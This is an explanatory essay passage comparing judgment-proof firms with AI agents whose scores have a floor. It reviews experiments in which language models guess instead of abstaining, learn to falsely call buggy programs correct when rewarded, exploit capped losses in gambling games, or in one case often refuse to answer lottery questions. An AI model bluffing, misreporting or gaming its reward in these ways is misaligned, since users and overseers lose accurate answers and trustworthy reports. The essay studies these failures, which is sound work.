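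A harder test used Safety Gym, a set of simulations in which a robot must reach a goal without touching hazards. In this version, touching a hazard ended the episode. The baselines were TRPO, a standard learning algorithm, and two methods that try to keep the number of collisions below a set limit, in this case zero. All three earned high rewards but kept colliding with hazards. The learned penalty greatly reduced the failure rate but also lowered rewards. When collisions did not end the episode, the agent with the learned penalty was still safer than the baselines, but it struggled to earn rewards while avoiding the hazards.

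*An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026) reduces the method to one rule: the agent tracks the highest and lowest values it has estimated for any situation and uses the difference as its penalty for failure. If its estimates range from −10 to 50, the penalty is 60. The penalty therefore grows as the agent finds more to gain, whereas the most that a company with fixed assets can lose never grows automatically with its potential gains.

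### Objectives that count only the best attempt

Some designers deliberately ignore bad outcomes. *Deep symbolic regression* (2019) trains a program to find a formula that fits a dataset. The user needs only one good formula and can throw the others away, so training improves only the top fraction of attempts. According to the paper, this "risk-seeking policy gradient" improves the best results at the expense of average and worst-case performance.

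An objective that counts only the best of several runs can favor recklessness even if the reward itself has no floor. Suppose a careful program scores 5 on every run, while a reckless one scores 10 on half its runs and −1,000 on the rest. The reckless program averages −495 per run. If only the best of 16 runs counts, its average rises to 9.98, because all 16 runs fail only about once in 65,000 tries.

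*Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) reports an experiment that isolates the preference for risk. An agent crossed a grid on which some squares gave a fixed reward and others gave rewards at random. The riskiest path averaged at most 2.25, with a one-in-eight chance of yielding twice its average. The best achievable average was about 2.99. An agent trained to maximize its best-case results took more risk than an ordinary agent, and behaved more like one as the researchers made the objective less extreme.

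Language model developers use a similar objective called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, this is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest scores 50% whether it gets one attempt or eight. A model that solves every problem a fifth of the time scores 20% with one attempt but 83% with eight. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) credits Tang and colleagues with first training models on pass@k, and Walder and Karkhanis with extending it to tasks that are scored rather than marked right or wrong.

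*Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) shows that pass@k training gives a right answer more weight when most other attempts at the same problem fail. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) works out the weights for the method of Tang and colleagues. Wrong answers get no weight, and a right answer counts only if it is the sole success among the k attempts. With eight attempts, this happens 38% of the time for a problem the model solves on one try in ten, but 3% of the time for one it solves half the time. This method therefore does little to make a fairly reliable model more reliable. Other versions of pass@k training do give weight to wrong answers.

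There are good reasons to train with pass@k. Ordinary training can concentrate on problems a model already solves and neglect harder ones, so *POPE* (2026) tried pass@k on hard reasoning problems. *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) rewards answers in groups of k to encourage models to explore different approaches.

*Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) explains why pass@k training can raise the chance of success in k attempts while lowering it for a user who gets only one. Walder and Karkhanis had already observed this effect in code generation. Pass@k training gives more weight to hard problems, and the changes that help the model solve them can make it worse at other problems. This is evidence of lower reliability, not of dangerous behavior. A failed answer to a math problem wastes only computing time if a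 checker discards it, but an agent that acts in the real world cannot undo the consequences of 15 failed attempts.

### How far the comparison with a firm's liability goes

An agent with positive rewards and no failure penalty resembles a firm with few assets and valuable future profits. Both have a reason to avoid failure, but that reason does not grow with the harm they could cause. Like the Texas producers, the simulated robots had fewer accidents when they had more to lose. For both agents and firms, the incentive is also weaker when the loss would come later, as with the workplace substances that cause illness only after many years.

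The designer of a reinforcement learning agent can set any penalty for failure, because the agent does not need money to receive a score of −2.3 million. Designers can therefore correct a penalty that is too small without changing the law, although very large penalties can make training slow or unstable.

Strict liability makes a firm weigh harm against the cost of care, whereas the penalty in Thomas and colleagues is meant to rule failure out. Its formula therefore includes the agent's possible rewards and the delay before failure, but not the harm. If failure happens anyway, an agent that receives the same penalty for every failure is like a bankrupt firm facing liability, because the penalty gives it no incentive to limit the damage.

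A penalty also works only if the agent expects to incur it. Martin and colleagues show that an idealized learning agent becomes more confident that its environment is safe each time it survives a risk, because it can never observe its own death. Suppose such an agent thinks it equally likely that its world is safe or that it has a 10% chance of dying at every step. After surviving 20 steps, it puts the probability of the dangerous world at only 11%. No penalty corrects this estimate, just as greater liability has little effect on a developer that underestimates the chance of disaster.

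The designer's main disadvantage compared with a court is having to say in advance what counts as failure. A court can decide after an accident that a company must pay for a harm nobody had thought of. Thomas and colleagues assume that an engineer can list the forbidden states, although their algorithm works out which other states lead to them. Listing failures is easy when failure means falling over or, for a language model, giving a wrong answer to a question with a known solution. But if the designer leaves a harm off the list, the agent receives no penalty for causing it, however large the penalties for listed harms are.

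## Experiments with language models that lose nothing by guessing

A wrong answer to a question with a known solution is one of the easiest failures to define, yet developers often don't penalize it. A common way to score a language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. "I don't know" therefore always scores 0, while a guess with a 5% chance of being right scores 0.05 on average. Guessing can raise the model's score and can't lower it, because the lowest possible score is 0.

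### Why tests reward confident mistakes

Language models often state falsehoods with confidence, which researchers call hallucination. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that the usual tests and training methods make hallucination persist. However little a model knows, some answer has a chance of being right, so guessing that answer has a higher expected score than abstention (answering "I don't know").

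Scoring wrong answers the same as abstentions distorts comparisons between models. Suppose two models each know the answers to 70 out of 100 multiple-choice questions with four options. One abstains on the other 30 and scores 70. The other guesses and scores 77.5 on average, while giving 22.5 wrong answers. A developer that chooses by score will pick the model that guesses. Of the tests on popular leaderboards that Kalai and colleagues reviewed, only WildBench gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and it gave very little.

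Training a model on right-or-wrong scores causes the same problem. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) report in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that such rewards often make a model's confidence a worse guide to its accuracy and lead to more wrong answers on other kinds of problems. They have the model state its confidence, then subtract from its reward the square of the gap between that confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). A model with a 70% chance of being right loses 0.21 on average if it states 70%, and 0.30 if it states 100%. The user can then use the stated confidence to decide whether to rely on the answer.

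### How sure a model should be before it answers

A more direct remedy is to take away points for wrong answers. If a wrong answer costs λ points and the model has a probability p of being right, answering earns on average

p − λ(1 − p).

Abstaining earns 0, so answering is better only if

p > λ/(1 + λ).

| Wrong-answer penalty (λ) | Confidence needed to answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 67% |
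| 5 | 83% |
| 10 | 91% |
| 20 | 95% |
| 100 | 99% |

The penalty gives the model an incentive to abstain when its confidence is low, but it provides no information about how likely the model's answer is to be correct.

### Penalties that exist only in the prompt

In *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025, later revised), Mohamadi, Wang and Li tested whether telling a model about the penalty is enough. They used 1,319 grade-school math problems, 1,273 medical exam questions and 448 graduate-level science questions. In the prompt, they set the penalty at 1, 5, 25 or 100 and asked the model to maximize its expected score. The 11 models were GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini from OpenAI, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash from Google, V3 and R1 from DeepSeek, two Llama models from Meta, two Qwen models from Alibaba, and Kimi K2 from Moonshot.

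None of the models abstained on a single medical question at any penalty, although they got between 6% and 36% of the questions wrong. At a penalty of 100, even a model that gets 6% wrong averages about −5 per question, whereas never answering would score 0. Abstention also stayed near zero on the math problems. But on the science questions, GPT-4o's abstention rate rose from 5% to 21% as the penalty increased to 100, and DeepSeek V3's rose from 2% to 11%.

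Mohamadi and colleagues conclude that training has left these models with a habit of answering that instructions cannot override. Overconfidence could produce much the same results. A model that estimates a 99.5% chance of being right should answer even at a penalty of 100, and if that estimate is too high, the model resembles the over-optimistic developer more than the judgment-proof one. One transcript suggests a habit, because DeepSeek V3, facing a penalty of 5, identified a question as ambiguous and wrote that abstaining was safest, but then gave a wrong number. On another question, however, DeepSeek R1 weighed a penalty of 25 and abstained, and two transcripts are too few to show which pattern is more common.

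The penalty in this experiment also existed only in the prompt. The models had not previously lost points for wrong answers under these rules, so the experiment measures how well they follow an instruction about risk.

These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. OpenAI's more recent models come much closer to maximizing expected value when a prompt gives them the odds, as the lottery experiments below show. But a model answering a test question has to estimate its own odds of being right, and size alone does not seem to solve that problem. In *TIAR*, Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a model with only 8 billion parameters to abstain. It was better than GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 at recognizing questions whose answers are unknown, though it knew far fewer facts. Their test stated no penalties, so it does not show how those newer models would respond to one.

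### Penalties applied during training

Mohamadi and colleagues then put the penalty into the reward, a method they call Reinforced Hesitation. They trained copies of a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on logic puzzles about an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. Almost the only difference between the copies was λ.

With no penalty, the model almost never abstained and got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. Models trained with penalties of 1, 2 and 5 got less than 2% wrong. They abstained on 5% to 10% of the easy puzzles and 60% to 95% of the hard ones, so they had learned to tell the two apart. At a penalty of 10, the model at one point abstained on 97% of the easy puzzles, but later went back to answering most of them. At 20, it ended up abstaining on every puzzle.

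The results on MATH, a set of competition problems, were less clear. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a larger model, Qwen3.5-4B, and tested it on the two hardest levels.

| Penalty in training (λ) | Right | "I don't know" | Wrong | Right when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.5% | 0.1% | 11.4% | 88.6% |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.1% | 6.3% | 93.3% |
| 2 | 85.8% | 8.2% | 6.1% | 93.4% |
| 5 | 81.8% | 13.0% | 5.2% | 94.0% |
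| 10 | 62.9% | 34.4% | 2.8% | 95.8% |

A penalty of 1 nearly halved the errors, while the share of right answers fell by less than a percentage point. Raising the penalty from 5 to 10 made the model give up 19 right answers per 100 questions to avoid 2.5 wrong ones. That is worth doing only if a wrong answer does more than about 7.6 times as much harm as a right one does good. The figures may be slightly too favorable, since Mohamadi and colleagues chose the best version of each model using the same problems on which they report results.

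They also trained a model to state its confidence, as Damani and colleagues do, and had it abstain when its confidence was below the threshold. With no penalty, it scored about the same as the models trained directly on the penalty. At penalties of 1, 2 and 5, the directly trained models scored between 1.5 and 4.4 points more per 100 questions.

When a model abstains, its question can also go to another model. Mohamadi and colleagues gave each MATH problem to the most cautious model first and moved to a less cautious one after each abstention. This got 90% of the problems right with an average of 1.6 queries per problem. But errors went back up to 10%, because the problems that every other model declined went to the one that loses nothing by guessing, much as low-revenue oil wells ended up with the smallest operators. Leaving out the model that loses nothing by guessing reduced errors to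 6.9% and left 4.6% of the problems unanswered.

### When a penalty silences a model

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, predict which penalties will make a model stop answering. If it gets a share p of its answers right before training, answering and abstaining earn the same on average when

λ = p/(1 − p).

This threshold comes from solving the confidence rule for the penalty. The model tested, Qwen2.5-1.5B, was right on 70% of the grade-school math problems it answered, so its threshold was 2.34.

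| Penalty (λ) | Accuracy needed to answer | Runs | Problems on which the model abstained after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 37% | 2 | 1% and 3% |
| 1.9 | 65% | 1 | 3% |
| 2.9 | 75% | 1 | 6% |
| 9.4 | 90% | 2 | 99% or more |

At the highest penalty, the model abstained even on problems it had solved in all eight attempts before training. This resembles a firm taking too much care, but it is more extreme, because a firm would stop well before closing a profitable business.

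The run at 2.9 was also above the threshold, so the model should have stopped answering there too, but it kept answering because its accuracy improved. The training method samples several responses to a question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. At first abstaining scored better than answering, so it became more common. But the model's answers also became more accurate, and within 40 training steps they passed the 75% needed. At 9.4 the model reached only about 80% before it stopped answering, and after that it had no more answers to learn from. Bottman and Oblomkov call this a race between improvement and collapse.

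The race may also explain the puzzle results, where the model almost stopped answering and then recovered at a penalty of 10, but did not recover at 20. On MATH, the model trained without a penalty got 89% right, which would put its threshold at about 7.7. A penalty of 10 is only 30% above that, so it is less surprising that the model kept answering most problems.

In their other experiments, the model gets a sure payoff for a claim that may be false, rather than for declining to answer. It has to say whether a computer program has a bug. Answering "correct" always earns 0.3, even if the program is buggy, because tests can prove a program wrong but not right. Answering "buggy" earns a reward r, but only if the model supplies an input on which the program fails. One model found a valid input 73.5% of the time when it tried, so reporting a bug earned more on average than hiding it only if r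 was above 0.41. With r at 0.39, the share of buggy programs it reported as buggy fell from 66% to zero within 20 steps. With r at 0.82, the share was 74% after 100 steps. Raising r to 1.2 increased it to 93%, but the model then also called more than half of the correct programs buggy.

A control experiment with logic problems confirmed that a model escapes by improving. Just below the threshold, Bottman and Oblomkov ran training four times with a checker that rewarded only valid work and four times with a lottery that rewarded the honest verdict at random. The average reward at the start was the same for both. All four runs with the checker ended between 68% and 85% honest. The lottery runs all ended at 1% or less, because getting better at the work did not raise the model's reward.

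The models that collapsed into bluffing still contained the information needed to answer correctly. Before training, Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a simple classifier to the models' internal activity to detect which answer was true. After the collapse, the classifier still ranked true cases above false ones 92% to 99% of the time. The false answers therefore came more from the payoffs than from a lack of information. The models were all small, with at most 3.8 billion parameters, and many of the thresholds come from only one or two runs.

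### Getting one model to follow different penalties

Training a separate model for every level of risk would require many models. Mohamadi and colleagues instead trained a single model with the penalty written in the prompt, but its abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 across the separate models.

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) identifies a technical reason why an earlier attempt of this kind failed. A widely used training algorithm divides the scores in each group of responses by their spread. If four of eight responses are right and four are wrong, the right ones get an adjusted score of +1 and the wrong ones get −1, whether the penalty for a wrong answer is 1 or 9. The algorithm therefore removes most of the effect of a larger penalty, much as clipping does for simulated robots.

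This cannot be the whole explanation, because Mohamadi and colleagues had already left out the division. Another problem, according to He and colleagues, is that questions with very large penalties dominate the training. For a target accuracy of t, the penalty is t/(1 − t), which is 9 at a target of 90% and 99 at 99%. Their method gradually shrinks all the rewards for high targets by the same factor. The confidence needed to answer stays the same, because it depends only on the ratio of penalty to reward.

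As the target in the prompt rose from 10% to 90%, the resulting model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 68% to 81%. That is still well short of 90%, so a user can raise the target to get more accurate answers but should not rely on the model to meet it.

TruthRL, an earlier method, fixes the penalty for a wrong answer at 1, which sets the threshold for answering at 50%. Pan and colleagues add a bonus of 1 − 2p for abstaining, where p is the share of the model's attempts at a question that were right. The bonus ranges from 1 if every attempt failed to −1 if every attempt succeeded. Because it is zero at 50%, the threshold stays the same, but the model has a stronger incentive to abstain below it and to answer above it. The modified method beat TruthRL on only 17 of 31 sets of questions, and each result comes from a single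 training run.

Training a separate component to judge a model's answers may work better than retraining the model. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026), a model answered trivia questions and a second, trained component decided which answers to release. Compared with a filter based on the original model's confidence, this component raised the share of questions answered from 20% to 31% and cut the error rate among those answers from 23% to 14.5%. Retraining the answering model brought no consistent gain, although Terven and colleagues were limited to a short training run. On another set of factual questions, the system with the second component still scored worse than it would have by never answering.

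### Language models in gambling games

Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, gave language models a game that limits the player's losses. The player starts with $1. Each round, a silver coin pays $1 for certain, while a gold coin wins or loses $10 at even odds. The game ends if the player runs out of money. A player who had to cover every loss would always choose silver, because gold averages zero. But a player with $1 who loses on gold gives up only that dollar, and nobody in the game covers the other $9.

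In a three-round game, starting with gold leads to an average final amount of $6.88 with the best play afterwards, compared with $6.50 for starting with silver. In a ten-round game, starting with silver is better, because choosing silver every time guarantees $11 and an early loss would end the game. Three models trained to reason at length (OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose gold in the short game and silver in the long one. Two models without that training chose silver in both. The reasoning models also chose silver in the short game when the prompt told them to answer quickly.

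In this game, better reasoning made the models more willing to exploit the floor. The evidence is thin, and Jarne Ornia and colleagues call it qualitative. The models were prompted to maximize expected returns, with no mention of anyone who would have to pay the debt. The experiment therefore shows that they could work out what a truncated downside is worth, but not that they would impose losses on someone else to profit from it. Gemini also reasoned inconsistently, capping the loss when it analyzed the short game but counting the full $10 in the last round of the long one.

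Jarne Ornia and colleagues also show why a bigger penalty may not help when an assistant's losses have a floor of this kind. Suppose a user will end the conversation if their satisfaction, now 10, drops to zero. A moderate answer has a 90% chance of adding 10 and a 10% chance of subtracting 20. An ambitious one has a 95% chance of adding 10 and a 5% chance of subtracting 100. If the full losses count, the moderate answer is better, with an average of 7 against 4.5. But if the assistant can lose only the remaining 10, the averages are 8 for the moderate answer and 9 for the ambitious one, so it picks the ambitious answer. Increasing the possible loss from 100 to 1,000 doesn't change its choice. The designer has to reward the safe alternative or make the assistant's score count what happens after the conversation ends.

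*Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on lotteries without a cap on losses. In one, the models chose between a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a smaller sure amount. GPT-4.1 valued the gamble at about 7.6 tokens, GPT-5.1 at 9.3 and GPT-5.6 at 9.5, which the paper counts as perfectly risk-neutral. Claude Opus 5 was more risk-averse than other leading models. Opus 5.5 was even more risk-averse and often refused to answer.

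A risk-neutral decision-maker can still take excessive risks. The owners in the launch example were risk-neutral, and they launched because their payoff left out most of the harm. Mikaelson and colleagues found that many of the newest models treat a choice as pure arithmetic and pay little attention to details such as legal constraints. The choices of such a model depend heavily on whoever specifies the payoffs. However, the lotteries all had even odds, and Mikaelson and colleagues warn that the results may not predict what a model does as an agent.

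### From wrong answers to catastrophes

The training experiments change little besides the size of the possible loss. The same model, trained on the same questions, guessed when there was no penalty for a wrong answer and abstained more when wrong answers were penalized. This is good evidence that a floor on the score can cause a model to take bad bets, but much weaker evidence about how to prevent a catastrophe.

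At λ = 10, a wrong date and a fatal dose both get a penalty of 10. A single failure penalty for robots has the same weakness. A developer can set a higher penalty for medical questions, but the worst medical mistake will still get the same penalty as the mildest.

The penalties in these experiments are also small compared with the losses in a disaster. The highest penalty in any of the training runs was 20, and in that run the model stopped answering. The launch in the opening example risks 500 to gain 2, so λ is 250 and the required confidence is 99.6%. A model that reliable makes one mistake in 250 attempts. If a training method compared eight attempts at a time, only about 3% of its groups would contain a mistake, and each of those groups would have a very large effect on the model.

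Tests also have answer keys, so a model loses points for every wrong answer on a math test, whereas a grader can miss an agent's dangerous action. The bug-finding experiment shows how quickly a model can learn to give false answers when they are always rewarded. Abstaining on a test earns zero points and harms nobody, but an agent that stops halfway through a surgical procedure or a software update may do more harm than one that continues.

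Caution learned on one kind of question may not carry over to another. The judge that Terven and colleagues trained on trivia did worse than never answering when it was tested on a different set of short factual questions, and the change from trivia to decisions that could kill people is far larger.

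## How much leading AI developers stand to lose

The most a court can take from a company depends on the company's finances, and a young AI developer's finances can change greatly in eighteen months.

### A bill for $20 billion

To test whether frontier developers are judgment-proof, Trout imagines that one of them suddenly owes $20 billion. He chose that amount because it is roughly the most that private insurers will cover. The largest accident and property policies, such as those for airlines and nuclear plants, pay out a few billion dollars each, and he estimates that no company's policies total more than $20 billion.

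Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay large damages. When Trout collected his figures in mid-2025, each had net assets (what it owns minus what it owes) in the hundreds of billions of dollars and a stock market value in the low trillions.

The start-ups were much weaker financially. Trout thinks such a bill could well have bankrupted companies like Mistral and Cohere, whose main assets were software, know-how and staff. Creditors cannot easily sell these, and California does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. Anthropic had annualized revenue (one month's revenue times twelve) of about $2 billion and a valuation of about $60 billion. Trout thinks it might have survived by raising more money, if the disaster had not frightened its investors.

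He left the question open for OpenAI, which lost an estimated $5 billion on revenue of $3.7 billion in 2024. Investors valued it at $300 billion in March 2025, but after a disaster they might have either put in more money or rushed to sell.

Trout considered xAI safer than the other start-ups, although its annualized revenue was only $100 million. It ran a supercomputer with 200,000 Nvidia chips, worth about $4 billion if xAI owned them, and its backer Elon Musk was worth about $374 billion. Musk's fortune is a weak reason for confidence because limited liability means victims would get none of it unless he chose to pay. SpaceX, which Musk also runs, raised $75 billion when it went public in June 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Victims of an xAI system could claim that money only if a court held SpaceX itself liable.

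A parent company does not automatically pay for its subsidiary's accidents, as the Bestfoods ruling on toxic sites showed. Victims of an accident caused by an Alphabet subsidiary could therefore recover at most Alphabet's net assets, and might recover less.

### Anthropic after its share sale

Trout's answer for Anthropic is out of date. Anthropic disclosed its finances in October 2026 in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that an American company files before it first sells shares to the public. It had raised $141 billion and had $131 billion on hand, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Williams (2026) points out in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* that only Google and Berkshire Hathaway, among companies other than banks, had larger cash reserves than Anthropic at the end of June.

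The share sale followed in November. Anthropic (2026) offered about 956 million new shares at $83 each, for a total of $79 billion before fees. That price valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). Constantin's *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (2026) reports that trading opened at $111.50, which briefly took the value above $2 trillion.

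Anthropic therefore has about $210 billion in cash, before subtracting fees and its spending since the filing. A $20 billion bill would have equaled a third of the company's value in mid-2025. It would equal 1.3% of the company's value at the November offer price, and about a tenth of its cash.

Anthropic had revenue of $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, and an operating loss of $567 million, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). The company also reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year. Mowshowitz explains that this loss arose because the company's own value rose, which forced it to revalue notes that were due to become shares. The loss did not reduce the cash available to pay anyone who might one day sue.

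Anthropic's commitments to its suppliers are a more serious drain. Rijo reports $895.4 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and spread over about two decades. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports another $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated computing payments outside that total. The $895 billion alone is about 13 times the company's annualized third-quarter revenue. Williams thinks annual revenue must grow to hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup the spending. If growth stalled, Anthropic's shareholders, like those of the indebted firms described earlier, could have more to gain from a gamble than from playing safe.

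### Who would share the money

In a bankruptcy, suppliers would compete with victims for the company's money. Suppose a disaster costs outsiders $1,000 billion and bankrupts a company with $210 billion in cash. Its suppliers claim $300 billion for broken contracts, less than the full contract price because they can rent the computers to someone else. If all the claims rank equally, everyone receives about 16 cents on the dollar, so the victims get $162 billion instead of the $210 billion they would get without the suppliers' claims.

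A developer's contracts with customers can also limit how much it owes them, for example by capping what a customer recovers at one year's fees. Under that cap, a bank that pays $2 million a year for an AI agent and loses $100 million through the agent's mistake would get back $2 million. The cap limits the developer's losses long before bankruptcy would, but the bank agreed to it and could have asked for a lower price or bought its own insurance. The cap doesn't limit claims by people who never signed the contract.

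A contract can also require the customer to pay if an outsider sues the developer. This gives the developer less reason to be careful, as long as the customer can pay. A promise from a small company with few assets does little to protect the developer in a large disaster.

Developers also make such promises to cover someone else's losses, which are called indemnities. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that the filing discloses indemnities with no upper limit. The filing also warns that customers may demand extra contractual protection because of the company's dispute with the Pentagon, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). Customers with enough bargaining power can therefore push liability back onto the developer. But even an uncapped indemnity is worth no more than the company's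 assets, and it adds another group of creditors with claims on those assets.

### Harms of $100 billion, $1 trillion and more

A company that survives a $20 billion bill may still be judgment-proof against a catastrophe. Trout based the $20 billion figure on the limits of insurance and says he takes no position on how large developers' liabilities could be. Friedman starts from past disasters instead. Hurricane Katrina caused an estimated $125 billion in damage, and the estimate he uses for the pandemic is $16 trillion.

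Anthropic could pay for a disaster as costly as Hurricane Katrina, at least on paper. Neither it nor any other company with net assets in the hundreds of billions could pay for a trillion-dollar disaster. But the owners stand to lose more than victims could collect, because a disaster that ruined the company would also destroy the expected future profits included in its share price, and victims would receive none of that value. At the November offer price, shareholders had $1.5 trillion to lose.

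The table roughly illustrates this using the earlier care formula for judgment-proof firms, in which spending x billion dollars on care reduces the chance of an accident to 0.1/(1 + x). It assumes that any accident wipes out the owners' $1.5 trillion.

| Harm | Share that $210 billion would cover | Efficient care (billions) | Care the owners choose (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 100% | 2.2 | 11.2 |
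| $1 trillion | 21% | 9.0 | 11.2 |
| $16 trillion | 1.3% | 39.0 | 11.2 |

With these numbers, the owners take more care than necessary against a trillion-dollar accident, even though the company could pay for only a fifth of it. Against a $16 trillion accident, they take less than a third of the efficient amount of care. The formula is only illustrative. The first row is the least realistic, because a company with $210 billion might survive a $100 billion bill, and its owners would then lose much less. Still, the calculation shows why a high share price can greatly strengthen deterrence while doing very little to help compensate victims.

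The floor also affects what investors need to know. Chakravorti (2026) objects in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else. A company writes a prospectus to tell investors what they could lose, and most of the cost of a $16 trillion disaster would fall on other people.

Shareholders' losses are an imperfect guide to Anthropic's decisions. As a public benefit corporation, it must by law balance its shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. Trustees elect a majority of the board, and they have no financial stake, so they would gain nothing from a gamble that pays off for shareholders. The founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters through a share that carries no right to profits. Mowshowitz doubts that the trustees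 will restrain the company much, because the founders and employees together can overrule them, and because he thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety.

### What insurers cover and what they exclude

Insurance could add to what victims collect, but Trout finds that it mostly covers small accidents. A developer may have separate policies for professional mistakes, for bodily injury and property damage, and for data breaches. Few of these policies mention AI, but brokers expect them to cover most of what has gone wrong so far, such as false statements by chatbots and copyright violations. Courts usually interpret ambiguous wording in the policyholder's favor.

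Insurance gives developers less protection against catastrophes. Trout considers it almost certain that existing policies exclude warlike acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. Each policy also limits the payment for a single mistake, however many people sue over it.

Insurers have begun to exclude AI by name. By late 2025, the American insurer AIG had asked regulators for permission to do so but said it had no plans to use the exclusions yet, according to Futurism's *Mind Your P's and C's*. An executive at another insurer, Mosaic, called AI "too much of a black box." At about the same time, Trout found that insurers were adding more AI exclusions to their policies as losses mounted. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) warns that the trend could hold back the use of AI. The paper, written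 for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, proposes four policies to build up an American market for AI insurance.

Insurers' retreat has mixed effects on a developer's incentives. If an insurer stops covering a $50 million accident, a rich developer bears the loss itself and has more reason to prevent it, but it also loses any safety advice or inspections the insurer provided. If a disaster causes damages many times the company's value, the exclusion barely changes what the owners lose and mainly removes money that victims could have collected.

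Anthropic warns investors that its insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). Nolan quotes a broader warning that no single insurer, and possibly not the whole industry, would have enough capacity. Trout's figures make that plausible. American property and casualty insurers have a combined surplus of about $1.1 trillion to cover unexpected losses of every kind, so one trillion-dollar claim would use up nearly all of it. Developers therefore cannot insure against a loss of that size at any premium.

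Insurers might do better with smaller AI risks. Semafor compares the situation to cyber insurance, where insurers suffered massive losses in the 2010s because they lacked the historical data to set premiums. They recovered by collecting data, raising premiums and narrowing coverage. Similar narrowing in AI insurance could exclude the catastrophes a developer wants covered.

Some developers may insure themselves. OpenAI discussed setting up a captive, an insurance company that a business owns to cover its own risks, according to *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms*. OpenAI said it had insurance but no captive. Microsoft, Meta and Google have used captives for older internet risks. A captive can set money aside for victims before a disaster, but unless it buys cover from other insurers, all of that money comes from the developer.

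### The prospect of a government rescue

Owners can expect to lose even less if they think the government might rescue the company. Economists call the resulting carelessness charity hazard. Suppose the owners of the firm with assets of 20 billion see a 50% chance that the government would rescue it after a disaster and let them keep 12 billion. They expect to lose 14 billion in a disaster instead of 20 billion. Under the earlier formula, they therefore cut their spending on care from 0.4 billion to 0.2 billion.

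The effect of a rescue on risk-taking depends on its terms. If the government took over the company, paid its victims and left the shareholders with nothing, the shareholders would lose as much as in a bankruptcy and have the same reason to be careful. But suppliers and lenders might still expect to be repaid, and so have less reason to watch the company, much as bank depositors may have watched their banks less closely when double liability protected them.

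Friedman, who wants developers to pay more, also explains why a government might hesitate to let one fail. A failing company might be close to a breakthrough in safety, and its staff and technology might go to less scrupulous competitors or foreign rivals. These reasons justify saving the company but not its shareholders, though in a crisis officials may not have time to separate the two. A developer that wants to be rescued also has a reason to make itself hard to replace.

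The American government's public position in 2026 gives developers little reassurance. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House adviser David Sacks want developers to be financially responsible for the safety of their products. Anthropic's relations with the government are worse still. President Trump said in February that he had told federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the company lists nationalization among the political risks in its filing, as Nolan reports.

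A company in that situation should not count on a generous rescue. But officials took these positions when no developer was close to failing, and the arguments for a rescue would be much stronger after a disaster. The prospect of a rescue also matters less to a company with $210 billion in cash than to one that a moderate accident could bankrupt.

### What developers have paid so far

A developer can incur a large liability and pay it, as Anthropic did when it settled for $1.5 billion with authors who sued over its alleged use of pirated books for training. Insurance did not cover the whole amount, according to Sellers, and Semafor reports that some of it would come from the company's own funds. The settlement equaled nearly 5% of the $32 billion Anthropic had raised from investors at that point. By November 2026 it equaled 0.1% of the company's value.

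Before the settlement, Anthropic's lawyers told the court that the damages could threaten the business. American copyright law lets courts award a set sum for each work, so the total can become enormous when a company copies many books. The case therefore brought a young developer closer to losing everything it had than any accident described here. But it is a poor guide to catastrophes, because the plaintiffs knew who had copied their books and the law already set damages for each one.

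How much developers stand to lose when their AI agents cause harm is still unclear. Eastland writes that few precedents establish who pays for such harm or how careful a developer must be. The user's instructions affect what an agent does, so a developer can argue that the user should pay. After Anthropic disclosed a breach involving its models in October 2026, a new federal task force demanded that companies report such incidents and "remedy any and all harm." The task force threatened consequences but did not specify them.

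This uncertainty weakens liability even for a company that could pay in full:

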